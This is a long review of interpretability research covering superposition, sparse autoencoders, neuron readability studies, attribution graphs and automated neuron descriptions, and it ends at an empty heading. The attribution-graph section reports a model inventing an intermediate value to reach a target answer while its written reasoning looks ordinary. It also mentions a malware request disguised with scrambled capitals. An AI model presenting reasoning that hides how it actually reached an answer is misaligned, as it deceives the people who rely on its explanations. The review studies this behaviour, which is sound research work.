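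Understanding the network affects both columns. One technique relies on the fact that some parts of the network vary a lot with one number in the input and hardly at all with another. Without this technique, the sub-cubic proof establishes an accuracy of 34.9% instead of 70.2%, for about the same number of operations. Among proofs of the same length, the proven accuracy also tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely. A more faithful explanation therefore gives a better proof, so proofs can help measure faithfulness, which is otherwise hard to do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing mechanistic explanations from any source.

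### Whether the method extends to larger networks

Later researchers improved the trade-off on other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine symmetries, such as the rotations of a solid. Its new explanation led to proofs that were shorter and guaranteed higher accuracy than those based on earlier explanations. So part of the apparent conflict between short proofs and strong ones came from incomplete understanding of the networks.

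*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the ordinary layers of neurons that the first networks lacked. It found that such a layer approximates an integral, and aimed for proofs whose length is proportional to the number of parameters. In general, proof length can't grow more slowly than that, because every parameter has to be read at least once. For a network with billions of parameters, such a proof would be far too long for a person but manageable for a computer.

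Such proofs are not yet feasible for large networks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. Automation could remove that bottleneck, but compounding approximation errors are a second one. Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices that determine attention. Each error was small, but the worst possible combination of them was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total error, so the proof established nothing. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the guarantee.

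Other recent work proves less about each network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a single circuit (a set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour) makes the same decisions as a short program over a stated range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism works the same way for all inputs close to a given one. Its bounds get looser as networks get wider, and in an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they were loose by 30.2 percentage points. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described proofs of accuracy and proofs about circuits as limited to small models.

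### Long explanations that people can use

The theorems limit how short a complete explanation can be, but people don't always need to read all of it to use it. A telephone directory with a million names and random seven-digit numbers has a complexity of about 23 million bits, so nobody could summarise it without losing information. Yet anyone can look up a person's number in under a minute. If interpretability means being able to predict or check a model's outputs, the directory is perfectly interpretable, although no short explanation of it exists.

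Suzuki and Wang consider whether a long explanation could be readable if it is regular. They argue that a regular text always has a short equivalent, just as a short program can print "01" a million times, so if no short explanation exists, no regular one does either. This is true of repetitive text, but a text can be well organised without being repetitive. Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code that none of them has read in full. The documentation states what each part does, so someone fixing one part doesn't have to read the rest. An explanation of a network organised this way would not violate either theorem, however long it was.

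A computer can also do most of the reading. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, the argument a person has to follow is much shorter than the list of the network's parameters, and nearly all of each proof's length is arithmetic. Someone who accepts the argument can leave the arithmetic to a computer and still be certain of the result, although the result covers only the network's accuracy, not everything it does.

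Source code is manageable because programmers divide it into parts whose effects on one another are limited and known. Nobody designs the parts of a trained network this way. An error in one entry of the directory affects no other entry, but each layer of a network works on the output of the layers before it, so a slightly wrong description of one layer may lead to a badly wrong account of the final output. In practice, these small errors often don't build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no reason for this short enough for a person to understand. If they are right, documentation that accurately described every part of a network could still fail to explain why the parts work together.

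## Whether the parts of large networks carry readable meanings

Documenting a network part by part only works if the parts mean something. The obvious parts are its neurons, but many of them seem to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. If that is right, training mixes meanings because this lowers the loss, and the same mixing that improves the network's performance makes it hard to read.

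### Why sharing neurons can lower the loss

The argument comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer hidden numbers and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the shorter list of hidden numbers, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The matrix W gives each feature a direction in the space of hidden numbers. Training adjusts W and the constants b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

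Suppose a network has to reproduce two features, "the text is in Korean" and "the text cites a court case", from a single hidden number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network adds no constants. If the network uses its hidden number only for Korean and always outputs 0 for court cases, it is wrong by 1 whenever a text cites a case, for an average loss of p. It could instead make the hidden number positive for Korean and negative for court cases. This works unless a text has both features, in which case they cancel and the network misses both, for an average loss of 2p².

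If both features are common (p = 0.8), sharing raises the loss from 0.8 to 1.28. If each occurs in one text in a hundred, sharing cuts the loss from 0.01 to 0.0002. The rarer the features, the less often they occur together and the more the network gains by sharing.

Two hidden numbers can represent five features as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is on, its two neighbours also register, at 31% of its strength. The other two readings are negative, and ReLU sets them to 0. Making each direction about 1.2 units long and adding −0.45 to each reading before ReLU removes the neighbours' false readings too. The active feature then reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and each neighbour reads 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. Two numbers can therefore represent five features perfectly if only one is on at a time. If two features that aren't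 neighbours are on together, both read 0, and the absent feature between them reads 0.45.

Elhage and colleagues found that training alone produces these arrangements. When all five features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a large network could in principle store a huge number of rare features with little interference.

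The experiments show that a network can benefit when features share neurons, but they don't prove that large networks do this, because the researchers chose the features themselves and made them rare and unrelated. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a network has two features and two neurons. One neuron outputs the sum of the features and the other outputs their difference, so both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

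### Unmixing features with sparse autoencoders

If features do share neurons, researchers have to separate them before they can read anything. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a short selection from a long dictionary of directions:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)

a′ = Df + d

loss = |a − a′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The original activity is a, and f has many more entries than a. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants c and d. The first part of the loss is lower when the reconstruction is more accurate, and the second penalises active entries, so that only a few are on for any token. A sparse autoencoder with five entries could learn the pentagon's five directions and have one active feature where the two hidden numbers look like a blend. For a language model, the dictionary may have millions of entries, and researchers label each one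 by looking at the texts that activate it.

The reconstruction leaves a lot out. According to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, when the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time replaced a language model's own activity at a single layer, the model usually predicted the next token only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, although a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, but that converting loss into computing power is difficult and that nobody really knew how to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

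Sparse autoencoders can also find features that seem meaningful in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the methods that produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that features from random language models scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. A likely reason is that text has patterns of its own, and a random network still turns each word into a distinctive set of numbers. A sparse autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "Tuesday" from an untrained network, so a clearly labelled feature is weak evidence about what a trained network computes.

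*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) proposes using behavioural tasks to check whether the extracted features match human concepts. But much of the work on extracting features is unnecessary if the neurons themselves are readable.

### A new reading of the old evidence

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the parts of large networks do carry readable meanings, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata had helped to establish the idea of superposition, and he works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. He returns to InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier that supplied the best-known examples of superposition.

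One of its neurons was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied such neurons partly by having a computer adjust an image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese technology press account of the essay, these images tended to pick up whiskers and fur because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what lowers the neuron's output. They concluded that it detects V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame or the nose of a car, and that round things suppress it.

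The other example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, including both cars and dogs. He knows of no other published circuit whose structure would fit superposition.

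His new experiments bear more directly on whether readable networks must perform worse. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata updated the architecture with improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the small versions, while different neurons responded to different kinds in the large ones.

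The toy models suggest that unrelated features will share neurons when neurons are scarce. Cammarata tested this by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 that signals could not bypass from 480 neurons to 10, then retraining the network from scratch. He reports that all ten neurons were readable but broader than the originals. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

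This is good evidence that image classifiers with too few neurons merge related features into broader ones. It doesn't refute the mathematics of the toy models because, unlike curves at different angles, the features in those models were unrelated by construction and had no broader category to merge into. A shortage of neurons presumably makes image classifiers less accurate rather than less readable, since a layer that merges ten angles loses information about the angle.

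Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 describes an image neuron that first detected rapeseed flowers, then yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli.

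Each step makes sense once someone has traced it, but enough sensible steps can connect almost any two things. A person who knew only that this neuron detects rapeseed flowers would not expect it to respond to broccoli, and explaining how a neuron came to have a mixture of meanings doesn't make the mixture predictable. If interpretability means being able to predict what a model will do, the neuron's description has to be tested separately on whether it predicts the neuron's responses.

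### How many neurons have one job

Early studies could not interpret most neurons in language models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that year, automated explanations worked for about 1.7% of neurons by the most generous measure.

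Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, are very different:

| Verdict on a neuron pole | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | 90% |
| Two related jobs | 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

Each neuron has a positive pole and a negative pole, one for each sign of its output. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

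Cammarata warns that the figures are tentative because they come from preliminary audits and depend on the layer and on how weak a response the auditor counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong responses. The result also depends on what the auditor treats as a single concept. If a neuron responds to closely related idioms in two languages, one auditor might record one concept and another two.

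Counting poles instead of neurons can also miss superposition. The hidden number in the earlier example was positive for Korean and negative for court cases, which is superposition by definition, yet an audit of its poles would find that each has one meaning. The count is still useful evidence about readability, because a person could read such a neuron, but it can't show that unrelated features never share a neuron.

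IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the claim stretches "readable" too far. "One main job, often with small related offshoots" is a looser standard than many people have in mind when they call a neuron readable, and this difference could explain some of the increase from 1.7%. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the tools also improved. The OpenAI project relied on automated explanations from 2023, while Cammarata's team could use AI agents to run experiments on individual neurons.

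### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) uses tests that depend less on anyone's opinion of what counts as a single concept. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) first tested how many neurons matter for each token. In every layer, they kept the 320 neurons with the strongest outputs out of the 4,096 in the chosen groups and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left alone one group that is always on. The loss rose by 2.9%. They also found that larger models need more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their neurons.

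Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest, but a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training, as Bushnaq pointed out. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from the unpredictability of text and can't be removed. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study of how loss falls with scale, the removable part was roughly inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power of 0.15. By that rule, a 2.9% rise in loss would be equivalent to training the model with about a third of the compute. This rough estimate suggests that the weak activations help the model somewhat in predicting text. The damage is also much less than Bushnaq described from one sparse autoencoder at one layer, even though the neuron test affected every layer.

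The second test examined what the neurons do. For each strong response, the researchers traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

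For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary language. A separate model, acting as a judge, used the descriptions in three ways:

- It predicted whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It guessed the neuron's output token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put the guesses in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that they could have repaired.
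- It wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description would distinguish it from the passages the neuron responds to. Passages about Utah or Denver would make a harder test. Also, if a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron responds, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for each real response.

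The 73% is more impressive because it measures how well the description can replace the neuron inside the working model. But it applies to strong responses, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's outputs. Tigges and colleagues find that stronger responses affect the model more and can be described more precisely. The descriptions do not explain what the many weak responses do together.

The choice of text could also affect all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should be most useful in unfamiliar situations, and should reveal more about what a model will do than reading the prompt would. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. A neuron that seems easy to interpret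 on ordinary web pages may behave differently on these.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks can be understood, but no obvious interest in the conclusion that neurons are the way to understand them. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview on the website of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had discussed "breakthrough results" in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders. Evidence from outside the company is still valuable.

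### What a neuron adds to the output

Later in November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows programme, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). In a language model, each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into concepts and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

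The first of three objections to studying neurons is that they respond to unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the name "John", which an automated description based on its inputs doesn't mention. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

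Another objection is that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, so findings about one layer may not apply to the next. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

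The 1% and Goodfire's 90% measure different things, so neither confirms the other's exact value. The John neuron has one clear effect and two unrelated triggers. It is readable to someone asking why the model said "John", but predicting when it will be active would require a list of Johns. Still, the two teams used different models and methods, and both found neurons far more orderly than researchers had believed in 2023.

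Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her main reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. Qwen3-32B, for example, has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, but its residual stream has only 5,120 numbers per token, or one for every 320 neurons. The neurons' outputs therefore can't all have separate places in the stream. The toy models are consistent with this view, because their hidden numbers only store features for later use, as the residual stream does. On this view, the 2022 theory could be right about the stream and wrong about neurons, and researchers could read the neurons without unmixing the stream.

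### If mixed meanings are avoidable

The superposition argument was one of the best reasons to think that nobody could understand a strong model after training, because it implied that minimizing the loss itself makes a model opaque. The modified InceptionV1 is a single counterexample, in which changes meant to improve learning also made the neurons readable without making the network larger. According to 高, Cammarata goes further and says that the better a model performs, the easier it is to interpret. He bases this on older and newer image networks and on language models, which differ in so many ways that performance may not be the cause. But if he is even partly right, some of the opacity attributed to good performance came from poor architecture and poor tools.

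Even if superposition is common, it does not make the conflict fundamental. A network shares neurons when it has too few to give each feature its own. Five hidden numbers would carry the pentagon's five features with no mixing and no errors, even when several are on at once. Readable parts would then require a larger network, but the lowest achievable error would stay the same. The network might have to be much larger, however, because adding neurons may also lead it to learn more features and run short of neurons again.

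Readable neurons would not by themselves make a network understandable. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million neuron poles, and if Cammarata's estimate applies to all of them, between 65,000 and 130,000 are not yet understood. A person reading one description every five seconds, day and night, would need about 190 days to read them all, and would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

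## How far people and AI tools can trace computations as models grow

How hard it is to follow neurons working together depends partly on how many contribute to each token. In November 2026, inneratom-ai estimated that number for 23 open models to see how it changes as models grow.

### Neurons per token

Goodfire's test had kept a fixed number of the strongest neurons in one model, which raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai instead set 2.9% as the largest allowed rise and looked for the smallest share of neurons that a model must keep on each token to stay within it. It tested 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that they run all their neurons on every token.

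In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
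| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The last column gives the average rise per doubling in model size, from the smallest model to the largest. Much of the difference between 20.5 and 1.4 arises because Gemma 3 covers a hundredfold range of sizes and Granite only a fourfold one. Design also matters, since the smallest Granite model needs more neurons per token than an OLMo model with over three times as many parameters.

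A person who spent five seconds on each description would need 19 hours to read the descriptions of the neurons behind one token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and more than 16 days for the largest. By this measure, the larger model is harder to follow, though it predicts better.

The measure is crude, though, because it does not show how many different things the neurons are doing. If 286,000 neurons fell into 500 groups that each did one job, a person might be able to follow the groups. A falling share also does not mean that larger models are easier to understand, since neurons that never respond lower the share without making the others easier to understand. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some early layers of a model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never responded to anything in a large and varied collection of text.

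A 2.9% rise in loss is also a larger share of the avoidable loss in a large model than in a small one. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one has a loss of 2.0, and that 1.7 of each comes from the unpredictability of text. The rise then adds about 7% to the small model's avoidable loss and 19% to the large model's. By that measure the test is looser for large models, and the number of neurons may grow faster than the table shows.

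Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but a component called the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. A neuron that receives only chemistry text will look like a chemistry neuron. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, but they found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons leaves out the group that is always on. Including that group raises the figure to about 18%, or to 12% when all the neurons are ranked together.

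### Tracing one answer

Most questions about a model don't require following every neuron. For example, someone who wants to know why a model answered "Austin" can ignore the parts that handle punctuation. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding the steps behind a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

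The method starts by training a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder:

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

y′(l) = Σ D(k→l) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ l

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) is the activity of the substitute's features, and y′(l) approximates what the model's own neurons would have added at that layer. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both poor approximations and active features, but here each feature can write to every later layer. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

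For a given prompt, the researchers then hold the model's attention fixed, so that information moves between tokens as it did originally. They also add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the model's. Each feature then adds its activity times a weight to the input of the features it connects to, and that amount is the strength of the connection. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 would add 2.0 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4 would add 1.2. These connections form the attribution graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the ones that matter least to the output. A person then groups similar features and names the groups.

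In Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning. The researchers tested the graph by changing the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with ones for California made it answer "Sacramento".

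Some graphs revealed steps that the output did not show. When asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" led it to write a different line ending in "habit". In another case, the model worked backwards from a calculation's target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, although its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation.

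These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report gaining what they considered satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and finding only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in those cases. Someone with training usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and each graph explains one token. A 500-word answer has roughly 650 tokens, so explaining all of them would take 650 to 1,300 hours. Many tokens are too predictable to need explaining, but a person could still trace only a few of the model's decisions.

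### What the graphs leave out

Shortening a graph makes it less complete, as Ameisen and colleagues show for a graph of a model completing an acronym. Their completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it almost nine times smaller and lowers its score by a third. That is a fairly small loss for anyone who wants the gist, but a rare or hidden influence on the answer may not be among the 27 nodes.

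Part of the computation is missing even before the graph is shortened. Without corrections, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time on a varied set of prompts. This was a hard test because the researchers had excluded easy tokens. The corrections close the gap, but nobody can interpret them. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, corrections made up almost all of the graph for the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

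Because the method holds attention fixed, it also can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had internally marked option B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. By default, the graph also omits features that stay inactive because others suppress them, even when that suppression produced the answer.

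More troubling, a graph may match the model's output but misrepresent how the model computed it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the substitute on a toy network whose true circuit is known. The substitute could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, and the penalty on active features could encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk. Their paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each feature could write to only one layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, which the researchers counted as one of the method's main advantages, but the model may really take some of the missing steps. Making the graph easier to read can therefore make it less faithful, although it does not change the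 model's own accuracy.

When the researchers disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. If that pattern holds generally, deeper models will be harder to trace with this method.

### Circuits made of neurons

The corrections are needed only because the substitute is imperfect. In November 2025, the research organisation Transluce traced circuits through the model's own neurons instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) first tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

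Arora and colleagues tested a circuit by setting every neuron outside it to its average value and checking whether the preference survived. They then set the neurons inside the circuit to their averages instead and checked that the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Earlier researchers had concluded that neurons gave much larger circuits than sparse autoencoders did. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to measuring the neuron layer's combined output instead of individual neurons, which made circuits about a hundred times larger, and partly to using a noisier method of estimating how much each component contributed.

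The figure of 200 is compatible with the hundreds of thousands of neurons per token in Gemma 3, because a behaviour can have a small circuit inside an enormous computation. The agreement test measures only the choice between two forms of a verb. It holds the neurons outside the circuit at their averages for sentences of the same kind, and these averages supply whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. By contrast, inneratom-ai's test sets the other neurons to zero and has the model predict ordinary text.

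Even a short list of neurons can have too many connections to explain briefly. Starting from the thousand most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between them to preserve over 80% of the behaviour. They also tested Anthropic's Dallas question. Their program found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model with a different method, which is good evidence that both methods were tracing something real. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. But the other 234 neurons also affected the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit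 still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Evidence from larger models

Nearly all this tracing took place on models that are small by current standards. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, several groups have rebuilt Anthropic's method, and one open version supports models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap could widen as models grow. The warning is an informed judgement, because no one has measured how often tracing succeeds on comparable answers in small and very large models.

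Larger models may be easier to trace in one respect. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features for the same idea in different languages more often than a smaller model did. They also found that it reused its addition features in texts that were not about arithmetic but required a sum. A model that shares mechanisms across tasks has fewer separate ones for a person to learn. However, the researchers call "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, even for simple prompts.

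### Whether people use what they can see

All of these methods assume that a person who can see how a model works will predict it better and catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some had a model that used two features, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw only a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the model's predictions were the same for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

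People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the people who could see the formula also gave estimates further from the actual sale price. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

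The likely reason is information overload. Participants who saw all eight weights did worst on several measures. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula became better at correcting the model. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that some apartments were unusual. Transparency did harm mainly by distracting people from the apartment itself, a problem that designers can fix.

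The participants were online workers earning a few dollars, and an experienced valuer with more time might have questioned the bathroom weight at once. The experiments also tested whether people notice a single wrong prediction. A formula may be more useful for noticing that a rule is wrong in general, as when doctors examine the curves of an additive model. Still, if interpretability means being able to predict or check a model, the formula made people better at predicting it but worse at checking it. A formula with eight weights is also far simpler than a graph with 55 nodes, so we can't assume that a person with such a graph will spot the model's errors.

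### Explanations that AI systems write and test

If people can't read that much, other AI systems may be able to read it for them. One such system produced the neuron descriptions in Transluce's study. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions. A second model, trained to imitate neurons, predicted the neuron's responses from each description, and the system kept the description that gave the best predictions. Goodfire's agents went further by experimenting on the neurons before describing them.

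Automation has since moved from single neurons to circuits. Arora and colleagues say that their later system, which traces and describes circuits end to end, largely solves the problem of having too many neurons to interpret. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community, enough to cover at most 15% of the neurons. So far, these projects have described parts of models and explained particular answers, but none has explained everything a large model does.

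As with the "John" neuron, an automatic description can miss what a neuron does. The description of the "say a capital" neuron was about the word "is" in references to state capitals. Only an experiment on the neuron's activity showed that it pushes the model towards naming a capital.

People can gain understanding from such work if they can check it. Finding the right neuron among hundreds of thousands is a job for a machine, but once an agent has found it, a person can follow a claim such as "turn this neuron down and the model will name the state" and watch the experiment. They then understand something about the model, just as a reader can understand a proof that someone else discovered.

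When one model writes 286,000 descriptions and a second model scores them, a person learns only the score, and the scoring model is as opaque as the model under study. The two language models may also share blind spots because they learned from similar text. The proofs about small transformers also relied on a computer, but it did arithmetic by rules that people know completely.

People can partly check the descriptions by sampling them. If 1% were wrong, a person who checked 300 at random would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors, so a clean sample is good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. That is a sensible reason to trust the procedure that produced the descriptions, as a hospital trusts a laboratory, but the person still can't say how the model reaches its answers. An error rate just under 1% would also leave more than 2,000 wrong descriptions among the neurons behind a single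 token, and a random sample would probably miss the few errors that mattered most.

An explanation that only another AI can check doesn't make a model interpretable in the sense of letting a person predict or check its outputs. It may still make the model safer to use if the checking AI is reliable, so progress in automated interpretation could improve safety without making models interpretable in this sense.

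### Teaching people what a network knows

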